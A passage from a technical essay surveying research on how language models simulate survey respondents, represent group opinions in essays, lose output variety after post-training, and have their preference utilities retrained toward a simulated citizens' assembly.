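where $P(y)$ is how often the second model produces questionnaire $y$, and each $\lambda_j$ is a correction for one answer to one question. Among all the distributions with the required shares, this one stays closest to the second model's output, as measured by KL divergence.

Suppose the second model fills in 100 questionnaires about requiring uniforms and banning phones. In 40 both answers are yes, in 40 both are no, and 20 are split evenly between yes-no and no-yes. Each policy then has 50% support, but the first model predicts 60% for each. Reweighting changes the mix to about 50 questionnaires with two yeses, 30 with two noes and 10 of each mixed pair. Both policies now have 60% support, and the link between the answers is as strong as before. If the answers were independent, the same shares would produce 48 mixed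 questionnaires instead of about 20.

To check whether their simulated people were as consistent as real ones, Huang and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely answers to related questions go together:

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\sum_j Y_j\bigr)}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of questions and $Y_j$ is the answer to question $j$. If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, their totals vary a lot from person to person, and alpha is high. It reaches 1 when each person gives the same answer to every question, and it is 0 when the answers are unrelated. Alpha is about 0.74 for the reweighted questionnaires about uniforms and phones and 0 for the independent answers, although the answer shares are identical.

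The tests used 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey (ESS) and 12 questions from TALIS, an international survey of teachers, about how well teachers think they can do their job. The table shows results for the model Qwen3.5-9B on groups of questions it had not seen in training. The error in shares is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the error in alpha is the average difference between the simulated and human alpha.

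| Training | ESS: error in shares | ESS: error in alpha | TALIS: error in shares | TALIS: error in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.507 | 0.061 | 0.809 |
| One question at a time | 0.024 | 0.363 | 0.017 | 0.642 |
| Questions in a fixed order, with earlier answers visible | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.094 |
| Full method | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Single-question training matched the shares as well as the full method did, but was far worse at producing respondents with consistent answers. The full method had the lowest error in alpha in all 12 combinations of survey, model and type of test. Most of the improvement in alpha came from training on whole questionnaires. On the ESS questions, the second model's error in alpha was 0.076 before any reweighting. Reweighting mainly improved the shares and the mix of answer combinations.

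This training doesn't need a very large survey. With questionnaires from only 1,000 people, the full method had an error in alpha of 0.066 on the ESS questions, compared with 0.406 for single-question training on the same people. However, the training data must link each person's answers. A dataset of group percentages, such as SubPOP, omits those links, so a developer would have to recover them from the original survey records.

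The simulated people were still less realistic than a fresh sample of real people, which would have an error in alpha of about 0.007 on the ESS questions. The results also cover only multiple-choice answers. Because alpha compares questions about the same underlying trait, a good score does not show that a simulated parent's views on uniforms fit her views on school funding.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to make a small model answer like a demographic group: telling it which group to imitate, and fine-tuning it on Reddit posts from members of that group. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, fine-tuning brought the answer shares closer to the real ones for eight of the ten groups. It did not do better at reproducing how answers to different questions correlate. The simulated correlations matched the human ones at 0.59 with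 fine-tuning and 0.63 with prompting, where 1 is a perfect match. For broad topics rather than single questions, the figures fell to 0.45 with fine-tuning and 0.36 with prompting.

This is only indirect evidence about coherent authors, because Williams and colleagues calculated the correlations from each group's average answers. They tested whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, and individuals within a group may show a different pattern. The study does show that answer shares can improve without the answers fitting together any better. Most earlier evaluations scored each question separately, as *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes, so they could not have detected this.

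### Authors who are too consistent

When a model writes an essay, each claim depends on the text before it and on what the model has learned, from a vast amount of text, about which opinions tend to appear together. Evidence from prompted models suggests that the model would therefore supply the correlations between opinions that separate answer shares leave out, but would make them too strong.

In *Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026), Suchecki and Florès created 14,000 synthetic respondents, each modelled on one real participant in the European Social Survey. They described each participant's country, circumstances and personal values to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then asked the models 15 questions on subjects such as immigration, religion and trust. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust an answer to fit earlier ones.

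To measure how varied the combinations of answers were, Suchecki and Florès calculated an effective number of dimensions:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_k \lambda_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the 15 questions. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one common pattern. The result is 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. A program that drew every answer independently from the overall shares would score close to 15, which is too high, whereas the two models scored too low.

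This excess consistency seems to come from the models relying on a few obvious clues in the description. When GPT-5-mini answered whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation that the descriptions could predict. For real people it accounted for 14%, and their country predicted their answers better. If a model uses the same few values to answer many questions, its answers will agree with each other more than a person's do. Asking the model again does not help much, because the variation between its repeated answers was only 12% of the individual variation that the descriptions left unexplained in people.

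Bang and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026, and found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in the models' simulated public as among Americans. The correlations were strongest in GPT-6.1-Sol, so newer models are not necessarily more realistic. However, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. Political scientists have long argued that most people's views are only loosely connected and that ideological consistency is common mainly among those who follow politics closely. In this respect, the simulated public resembles party activists more than the general public.

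Making the answers more random lowers these correlations, but it also makes simulated people less consistent than real people, who mostly gave similar answers when asked the same question ten days apart. With the usual ways of adding variety, such as telling the model that people hold mixed views, one model's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people.

Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person lasting quirks. Their method randomly draws how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about six broad values, and whether they lean left or right of their own political side on each topic. People who follow politics less get more of these deviations. The method then adjusts the answers to match published totals for the public and for each party, without using any individual's answers. In one test, where the simulated answers were nearly as stable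 as real people's, the method's error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with at least 2.24 for ordinary descriptions adjusted to give stable answers. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on the same measure.

A language model may not be the best tool for choosing the combination of views. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a 68-question survey as Lithuanian employees and scored how well the results matched those of real employees. The best model got 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that joins separate answer distributions using the correlations between them, got 0.82 without any language model. Real answers from the same people got 0.89.

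### Persons, camps and combinations

For a sampled essay, the two-step draw described earlier should therefore pick a person, not just an answer. If survey records are available, the simplest method is to pick one respondent at random and give the model all of that person's relevant answers before it writes. The model then has to argue for that person's combination of views, but it doesn't have to invent one. If the records are missing, statistical methods or simulated people can supply the combination, though any mistake in how they combine views will carry over into the essays.

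An author produced this way may hold views that don't fit a single outlook. A parent might want compulsory uniforms, strongly oppose sending anyone home, and think the school shouldn't restrict phones. A reader might find an essay by a consistent disciplinarian more convincing, but the parent with mixed views may well be more typical of the group.

A modal essay can avoid most of this problem by arguing for uniforms and leaving the other questions out. If it has to cover several questions, it should argue for the most common combination of views, and its label should give the share of members who hold all of those views. In the table of views about uniforms, the label would be 35%, not 60%. With many questions, only a few people may hold even the most common combination, which makes it harder to call the essay the group's view.

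An overview essay can report each question's shares accurately and still mislead. A reader who learns that 60% want uniforms, 60% want the same uniform for everyone and 60% want pupils sent home may picture one strict camp with 60% of the members. A better overview would say that the largest camp, at 35%, wants a single uniform but doesn't want pupils sent home, while another 25% want pupils sent home but prefer separate uniforms for boys and girls. It would describe the opponents' views in the same way.

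Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so listing every combination soon becomes impossible. The writer has to group people with similar views, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues' algorithm grouped people who voted alike. If only the separate shares for each question are available, the writer can still report them one question at a time in the overview, but has no basis for describing groups.

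## Whether models can draw views in prose as well as they can report shares

A developer who has one respondent's answers can give them to the model and ask for that person's essay. Without those answers, the model must vary its stance across requests in the right proportions to write sampled essays, and a reader can't tell from a single essay whether it does. A weighted overview requires a different skill, stating the correct share (such as 60%), which the model can get right in one attempt.

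A model can report shares accurately but fail to draw views in those proportions when it writes essays. Suppose 60% of a group supports uniforms, and the model estimates this share correctly. If it always writes its most probable text, it reports 60% support every time, as a reader would want. But its essays also favour uniforms every time, because support is the more common view.

### Describing odds and drawing from them

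This problem appears even when the model needs no knowledge of people. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it for a flip. The model gave heads and tails probabilities far from those in the prompt. It did much better when it stated the odds or wrote out a run of 30 flips.

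They then tried the same three methods on survey questions with five models of that time. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the real shares was 0.550 when they read its probabilities for the option letters, 0.278 when it wrote 30 letters in a row as if 30 people were answering, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363. Stating percentages was the best method for all five models, and writing 30 letters gave errors 9% to 44% larger. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because 30 answers drawn at random from the real shares would be off by 0.115 on average.

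Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, although it described the odds correctly when asked. They also had it answer 100 Pew questions as 100 different personas. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 relative to the public's, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked once for the public's shares. The two errors were almost unrelated across questions (correlation 0.008), so the personas' answers were little or no closer to the public's on questions where the model estimated the shares more accurately.

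In 57% of the persona and question pairs that Jang and colleagues repeated, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls. That alone isn't necessarily a fault, because real people mostly repeat their answers too. But the pooled error of 0.46 shows that the personas disagreed with one another less than the public does. If they disagreed as much, a computer could draw a persona at random and have the model write that person's essay.

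### Free-text answers with and without assistant training

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), the closest experiment to essay writing, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 four-option Pew questions about the economy. It tested seven conditions: no group named, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

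In one task, each model gave 100 short answers to every question in its own words, without seeing the options. A judge model then matched each answer to an option. The base models continued a transcript of an interviewer questioning a participant, while the post-trained models were told to simulate a participant. In the other task, the models saw the options and stated the percentage of people who would choose each. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

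| Model | Stating the shares | Answering in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |
| Equal share for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

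The base models did better than the post-trained models at free-text answers in every pair and every condition. The post-trained models were better at stating shares in two of the three pairs. Their free-text answers repeated one another more, sharing 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' answers did, even at a raised temperature, which makes a model's choices more random.

However, the base models did well only in comparison with the post-trained models. On this measure, they beat a baseline that gives every option an equal share in 11 of 21 comparisons. A perfect sampler would score about 0.07 with 100 answers to an evenly divided question. On the Wasserstein distance, the base models beat the equal-shares baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their mistakes tended to fall on neighbouring options. The base and post-trained models were also given different prompts, which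 may explain some of the difference between them.

The shares that models report are not precise enough for an overview either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.142, which on a two-option question would mean reporting 60% support as about 46% or 74%. An overview that used the lower figure would name the wrong side as the majority.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that the differences between the six named groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the post-trained models' answers. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups resembled each other.

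Suppose again that 80% of primary parents and 40% of secondary parents favour uniforms, a gap of 40 points. A base model with the average error would shrink the gap to about 28 points. A post-trained model would widen it to about 80 points, so it might show almost all primary parents favouring uniforms and most secondary parents opposing them.

The experiment has other limits. Pew collected the answers in 2019, several years before the models' training data ends, and the questions covered only economics. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the strongest models, because the developers don't release the base versions.

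### What ordinary post-training costs, and a partial repair

The same problem appears beyond economic questions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on seven datasets, most of which record how people's answers vary. The post-trained version was further from the real shares on every dataset. They also developed a training method to correct this and applied it to the base versions. The table shows the range of Jensen–Shannon divergences across the three models on two of the datasets, calculated from the models' option probabilities.

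| Questions | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in many countries | 0.088–0.108 | 0.163–0.274 | 0.077–0.091 |
| UK opinions from the Habermas Machine study | 0.127–0.155 | 0.242–0.436 | 0.123–0.151 |

Each training example in Spectrum Tuning begins with a description of a source, such as one person's survey answers or poems in a certain form. Several outputs from that source follow in random order, and only the outputs count toward the loss. The model sees only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability as widely as the source's outputs vary. By predicting later outputs, it learns to adjust to the ones it has already seen. The training and test data came from more than 40 sources in total, and no source supplied both.

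Across 21 comparisons of answer shares, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. It therefore avoids most of the damage from ordinary post-training but often adds little to the base model's abilities. The results were similar for prose, where a lower loss means that the model gave more probability to what people wrote. On opinions from the Habermas Machine study, the base version of Gemma-3-12B had a loss of 928, compared with 930 after Spectrum Tuning and 1,070 for the ordinary assistant.

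The repaired models also followed task descriptions much better than base models did. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, Gemma with Spectrum Tuning produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts when given only a task description, while the other two versions each produced no more than about six.

The method's main weakness for essays is that the tuned models lack some of an ordinary assistant's abilities. They did worse on general tests and often ignored requests for a particular length, such as a couple of paragraphs. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suspect their method works best for short outputs. They tested models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

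### Variety within each side

A computer can choose an essay's stance at random, but the model still has to supply the reasons. A hundred essays could match the group's 60/40 split and still be a poor sample of its views if every opposing essay complained about cost.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this kind of variety in creative tasks. They mapped human and model texts to points, placing similar texts close together, and counted a human text as covered if at least one model text fell within a set distance of it. To learn what score was realistic, they ran the same test with a second sample of human texts, equal in number to the model's.

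| Task | Covered by models | Covered by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | 0.352 | 0.889 |
| Lists of unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 |

These figures are averages for five post-trained models at two temperatures. Raising the temperature increased coverage but also put more of the models' texts outside the range of human writing. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and combining several models' outputs still left coverage below the human level.

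The models fell furthest behind on unusual texts, those that resembled few human texts. If this were also true of opinion essays, the models would often write about cost and bullying but rarely about a child whose skin reacts to the fabric. But none of the tasks was political, and people may give a narrower range of reasons for a policy than uses for a rope.

Book reviews are somewhat closer to opinion essays. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared reviews by readers with reviews by models. Some models covered nearly the full range of readers' perspectives but expressed the rarer ones too seldom. Such a model could list the group's reasons in an overview, yet give them in the wrong proportions across a hundred sampled essays.

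### One character or less randomness

Grief-Albert and colleagues consider two explanations for why post-trained models draw views so poorly. One comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A post-trained model that answers as a Democrat would be simulating the Assistant imitating a Democrat, so all its Democrats would reflect one character's idea of what Democrats think. The same character is helpful and well informed, so it gives good estimates when asked for percentages.

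The other explanation is that post-training simply makes likely texts more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe one way this could happen. Many assistants learn from people's ratings, and raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, they gave higher ratings to the kind of text that a base model finds more probable. When several responses are equally good, training on such ratings changes the base model's probabilities to

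$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text and $\beta$ is how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. At $\gamma = 5$, a 60/40 split between essays for and against uniforms becomes 88/12.

The same change makes stated shares more reliable. Suppose the base model writes "60%" half the time, and "50%" or "70%" a quarter of the time each. At $\gamma = 5$, it writes "60%" about 94% of the time. Less randomness could therefore explain, without reference to an assistant character, why post-training makes models better at stating shares and worse at drawing views.

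Reduced randomness could also explain some of the exaggerated differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another favour uniforms, the formula turns those shares into 88% and 12%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 77. But if the groups have 80% and 60% support, the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 12, because both shares move toward 100%. Comparing groups with the same majority view could therefore test this explanation. If post-training only reduces randomness, these groups should look more alike than they really are, whereas an assistant working from stereotypes would probably exaggerate their differences too.

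Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's answers for different groups pass through the same internal representations. They also want to know at which stage of post-training the variety disappears. Jang and colleagues found that variety shrank at every stage of post-training in the open model OLMo-2. The average distance between the model's answers and the odds it had been told to follow rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model lost most of its variety at the first of these stages, while a chat model trained in the same stages lost it during preference training.

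These results show that raters' taste for familiar text can't be the whole cause, though they don't decide between the explanations. Jang and colleagues saw the same loss in a Mistral model whose training, as published, involved no human ratings. They also found that GPT-4o, when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, returned 42 in 78% of calls. That request involved no group to imitate, so at least some of the loss seems to be a more general failure to vary.

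If reduced randomness were the only problem, raising the temperature should largely fix it. In tests by Meister and colleagues, adjusting the temperature cut the error in GPT-4's option probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, but cut Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o put so much probability on one answer that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, far above OpenAI's limit of 2.

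### Prompts that restore some variety

Models report probabilities better than they follow them, so one remedy is to have the model report the probabilities and let software make the draw. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses at once, each with its probability. For the uniforms group, a user could ask for five members' essays this way and let a random number generator pick one according to the probabilities. In creative writing, the method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

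Asking a model to give a probability with each answer, as verbalized sampling does, may add little to asking for the list alone. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 84% of the valid ones with verbalized sampling and 90% with the plain request. A varied list also may not be representative, since five essays can make five different arguments for uniforms and none against.

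Varying the prompt is another option. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the persona's place in the prompt. This reduced the error of GPT-4o's pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the differences between its simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the change did more than add noise. An essay request has no answer options to reorder, but rewording alone made four small models' answers to five open-ended survey tasks more varied. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The open-ended results don't show whether the added variety matches the variety in people's answers.

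*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which the model drafts a short plan at a raised temperature and a separate call turns the plan into a full response. But if nearly all the plans favour uniforms, the essays will too. Varied plans are more useful for finding different reasons to support a side that a computer has already drawn.

### Models trained on a group's answers

Most of the models above had no training on opinion shares. Such training does restore variety when models answer with option letters. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small post-trained models on individual answers from three large surveys. They measured variety by the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same. For the uniforms group, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. A model that always favours uniforms scores 1, about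 1.9 times the human figure.

Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could make a model worse, since the one that began closest to the human level became less varied before it improved. The measure ignores which answer is more common, so a model that gave uniforms 40% support would still score as a perfect match for the group.

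The same four models also learned to write computer programs from human examples. Before training, two wrote programs that were too similar to one another and two wrote programs that were too varied. Training moved all four closer to the human level of variety. A model can therefore learn the right amount of variety in longer texts if it trains on such texts, but training on the letters of survey answers gives it no examples of essays.

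Skobelev and colleagues prove a general limit on how far a model's variety can be from the human level. If $C(p)$ is the chance that two human texts match and $C(q)$ is the chance that two of the model's texts match, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

When a model answers with an option letter at a KL divergence of 0.01 from the group, its probability of choosing an option can differ from the group's by at most 0.1. A 500-token essay with the same divergence at every token has a total divergence of 5, which raises the limit to about 2.2. That guarantees nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A model can fit the group very closely at each token and still write essays with far too little variety.

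Other researchers have trained a model to draw answers in the right proportions. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small Qwen model answer each question many times and rewarded each answer $x$ by

$$A = 2\,\bigl(q(x) - \hat p(x)\bigr)$$

where $q(x)$ is the target share and $\hat p(x)$ is the share of the model's other attempts that gave the same answer. If 80% of the other attempts favour uniforms and the target is 60%, another answer in favour gets −0.4 and an answer against gets +0.4.

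After the model trained on national opinion data and draws from an urn, its excess error on new prompts of both kinds fell by 80% to 92%. Excess error is the error beyond what a perfect sampler would make with the same number of draws. When the prompts didn't state the shares and the model had to infer them, for instance from the respondent's country, the error still fell by 56% to 69%. In these tests, the model gave single answers from a short list. Applying the method to free text would require a way to score how similar two essays are, which Arabi and colleagues leave to future work.

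They also found that the more usual approach, cross-entropy training on stated shares, lowered the same model's score on an instruction-following test by 23 percentage points. The shares in this case were for coins and other simple random processes. Their own method barely changed the score. If survey training does similar damage, all three kinds of essay could get worse, though a larger model might lose less.

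No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a group's answer shares and then asked it to state those shares in a sentence. A model that learned the shares could still misstate them, for example by giving A a probability of exactly 0.60 but writing that three quarters of parents favour uniforms. Jo's finding that free-form answers did not noticeably change after such training is a reason to doubt that what a model learns about shares would carry over to its prose.

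## What the essay should say when the group's choices are a target for the model's own utilities

A synthetic respondent works if its answers match those of the people it replaces, whether or not it has preferences of its own. For example, the fine-tuned models in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) correctly predicted which of two policies a citizen preferred in about 70% to 77% of cases.

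Other researchers use a group's choices to change what the model itself prefers. They worry that AI agents will pursue goals nobody chose, so they want the agents' goals to come from a group of people. The group's choices supply target utilities, which are numerical preference strengths that training tries to give the model.

With this aim, an essay on school uniforms should express the model's own preference. An overview would hide that preference, and a sampled essay would make it appear to change from one request to the next. The modal essay would show which side the model prefers, but a 60/40 split doesn't determine how strongly the model should favour uniforms.

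### Rewriting a model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They first measured the preferences of 23 existing models by describing two possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asking which the model would prefer, A or B. A single set of utilities summarised the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Some of those utilities were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

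Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen by lot. To simulate the assembly, they drew six profiles for each question from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then voted as each citizen. Unlike members of a real assembly, the simulated citizens did not discuss the questions.

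Mazeika and colleagues used the share of the six votes as a soft target to train a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same cross-entropy loss that researchers use to fit survey answers. They added a second term that penalised changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary instructions, to protect its general abilities. The dataset had 373 outcomes, which can form 69,378 pairs. They used 12,746 of these pairs, 10,196 for training and 2,550 for testing.

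The model's preferred option matched the assembly's majority vote on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% after. The test questions used new pairs of outcomes, but each outcome had appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the result mainly shows that the model learned where familiar outcomes rank. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias, because the model's utilities for US policies, again measured with A/B choices, moved away from the cluster where most language models sit.

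One of Mazeika and colleagues' tests is closer to an essay. They asked questions without listing options, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and counted how often the model gave the answer with the highest utility according to its own pairwise choices. The largest models did this more than 60% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did it 36.6% of the time before the rewriting and 30.0% afterwards, and Mazeika and colleagues describe this behavior as mostly preserved.

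That score compares a model's free answers with its own utilities, not with the assembly's choices. An answer also counts only if it chooses the top option, as a model that writes modal essays would. A model that favoured uniforms in 60% of its free answers would score only 60% on that question, even if it had learned the group's shares perfectly. So training on shares could have lowered the score just by making the model less decisive.

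The main test has a related problem, because it uses the group's shares for training but only the majority's choice for scoring. A model would score 100% whether it gave the majority's option a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 on every question. The rise to 90.6% shows that the model usually gives the majority's option the higher probability, but not that its probabilities match the group's shares.

### A weak preference or two strong camps

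To turn choices into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies around an average $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$, following a bell curve. If $s$ is the combined spread of two outcomes $x$ and $y$, the probability $p$ of choosing $x$ is then

$$p = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

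$d$ is the gap between the two averages, measured in units of their combined spread. $\Phi$ converts that gap into a probability: 50% for a gap of zero, 84% for a gap of one and 98% for a gap of two. A 60% share corresponds to a gap of only 0.25, so by this formula a model that chooses uniforms 60% of the time weakly prefers them.

A share of 0.60 in the training data can come from groups whose members feel quite differently about uniforms. In one, everyone is nearly indifferent and would choose uniforms on six days out of ten. In another, 60% badly want uniforms and 40% can't stand them.

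The usual way of measuring a model's preferences supports the first interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picked the same letter in either order. Averaging over both orders turned these cases into 50/50 choices, and the utilities then fitted the model's other choices better. That is good evidence that an even split means indifference within a single model. In a group, however, an even split can also mean that two halves disagree strongly, and a model that learns to reproduce this split will look indifferent.

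Comparisons with other outcomes can help distinguish a nearly indifferent group from a divided one. Suppose members also compare uniforms with closing the school library, which they rate 1.5 units below having no uniforms. If everyone is nearly indifferent about uniforms, with a gap of 0.25 and a combined spread of 1, about 96% will prefer uniforms to losing the library. If opinions are divided, with a gap of 1 and a combined spread of 4, 60% still prefer uniforms to no uniforms, but only 73% will prefer uniforms to losing the library, because the other 27% dislike uniforms enough to give up the library.

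The strength of a preference matters because an agent has to weigh it against others. Suppose each supporter gains 10 units from uniforms and each opponent loses 10. The average member gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units, so uniforms are worth having even if they also take 1 unit from everyone. In a second group, where members gain or lose only 1 unit each, the average gain is 0.2 units and the same loss outweighs it. The right decision differs between the groups, although 60% of each supports uniforms.

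### The lukewarm essay

A model that treated the gap of 0.25 as a weak preference would write a fourth kind of essay, a lukewarm one. It would argue that uniforms are probably slightly better but that the choice isn't very important. Like a modal essay, it would always take the majority's side, but it would lack the majority's conviction, so no member of a group with two strong camps would write it.

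A developer may still prefer the lukewarm essay, because an AI agent with only mild views on questions that divide the public wouldn't campaign for uniforms against the wishes of 40% of parents. But the same agent would give up uniforms to save a trivial sum, even if both camps thought the issue far more important than that. A lukewarm essay would misdescribe such a group, and the mild preference behind it may also lead the agent to act badly.

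The random-utility formula could also justify sampling the essay's position. If utilities vary from one occasion to the next, the model could draw a new utility for each outcome whenever it writes and argue for the outcome with the higher utility. It would then favour uniforms in 60% of its essays. But variation that is normal between people looks like a fault in a single agent, which might order uniforms one week and return them the next.

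### How reliable the assembly's votes are

The target shares in *Utility Engineering* come from only six votes each. Suppose 60% of the simulated population would choose uniforms. The probability that at least four of six randomly drawn citizens do so is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{6} \binom{6}{k} 0.6^k \, 0.4^{6-k} \approx 0.54$$

On a 60/40 question, the vote ends in a 3–3 tie 28% of the time and goes against the true majority 18% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues give no rule for scoring ties. If they left ties out, a model that always chose the true majority's side would still match the assembly's vote only 75% of the time.

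A score of 90.6% is therefore possible only if most of the test questions were less evenly divided than 60/40. Even if the model made no mistakes on those questions, at most about 38% of the scored questions could have been as close as 60/40. Some pairs of outcomes are much easier. For example, nearly everyone would rather receive \$500,000 than \$10. The score is weak evidence about closely divided questions like the one about uniforms.

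The noise does less harm in training. A single target is typically off by about 20 percentage points, but the errors go in both directions, and each outcome appears in many different pairs. But about 5% of 60/40 questions get a unanimous vote for uniforms, which corresponds to an infinitely strong preference in the random-utility formula.

More simulated citizens would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't help if they didn't vote like real people. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. Across six models, including GPT-6-sol, the shares of personas choosing each position were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the real shares. On a housing question, 98% of GPT-6-sol's personas chose the same position, compared with 53% of real respondents. Training on the personas' answers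 would turn a utility gap of 0.08 into one of about 2. The model would then have a strong preference on a question that splits people almost evenly, which is the opposite error from the lukewarm essay. The mismatch also appeared with American personas.

Letting the simulated citizens deliberate may not fix this. In the debates that Jang, Min and colleagues ran, between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. But in five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same outcome even when the agents couldn't see what the others had written.

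Real people's choices might be a better source of targets, with a model predicting the missing ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that when fewer than 30% of participants supplied their preferences, the sample combined with a fine-tuned model's predictions estimated the whole population's preferences more accurately than the sample alone.

### What pooled choices leave out

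Even perfect survey data can fail to show how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A model trained on everyone's choices learns to leave it out. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 units, but the training data shows only that four in five prefer other content.

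Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is absent from the model's input, such as income. They prove that comparisons alone can't always identify which option has the highest average utility, however many comparisons people make. Questions like the one about the library can therefore show that uniforms are divisive, but they can't reliably establish how much each side cares.

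They also prove that when the data covers all pairs equally, the most common method instead ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others. This method gives each option one utility and uses a logistic formula to predict choices. The resulting ranking can go against the majority. Suppose the group ranks three policies as follows.

| Share of group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
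|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full uniform | Plain colours | No uniforms |
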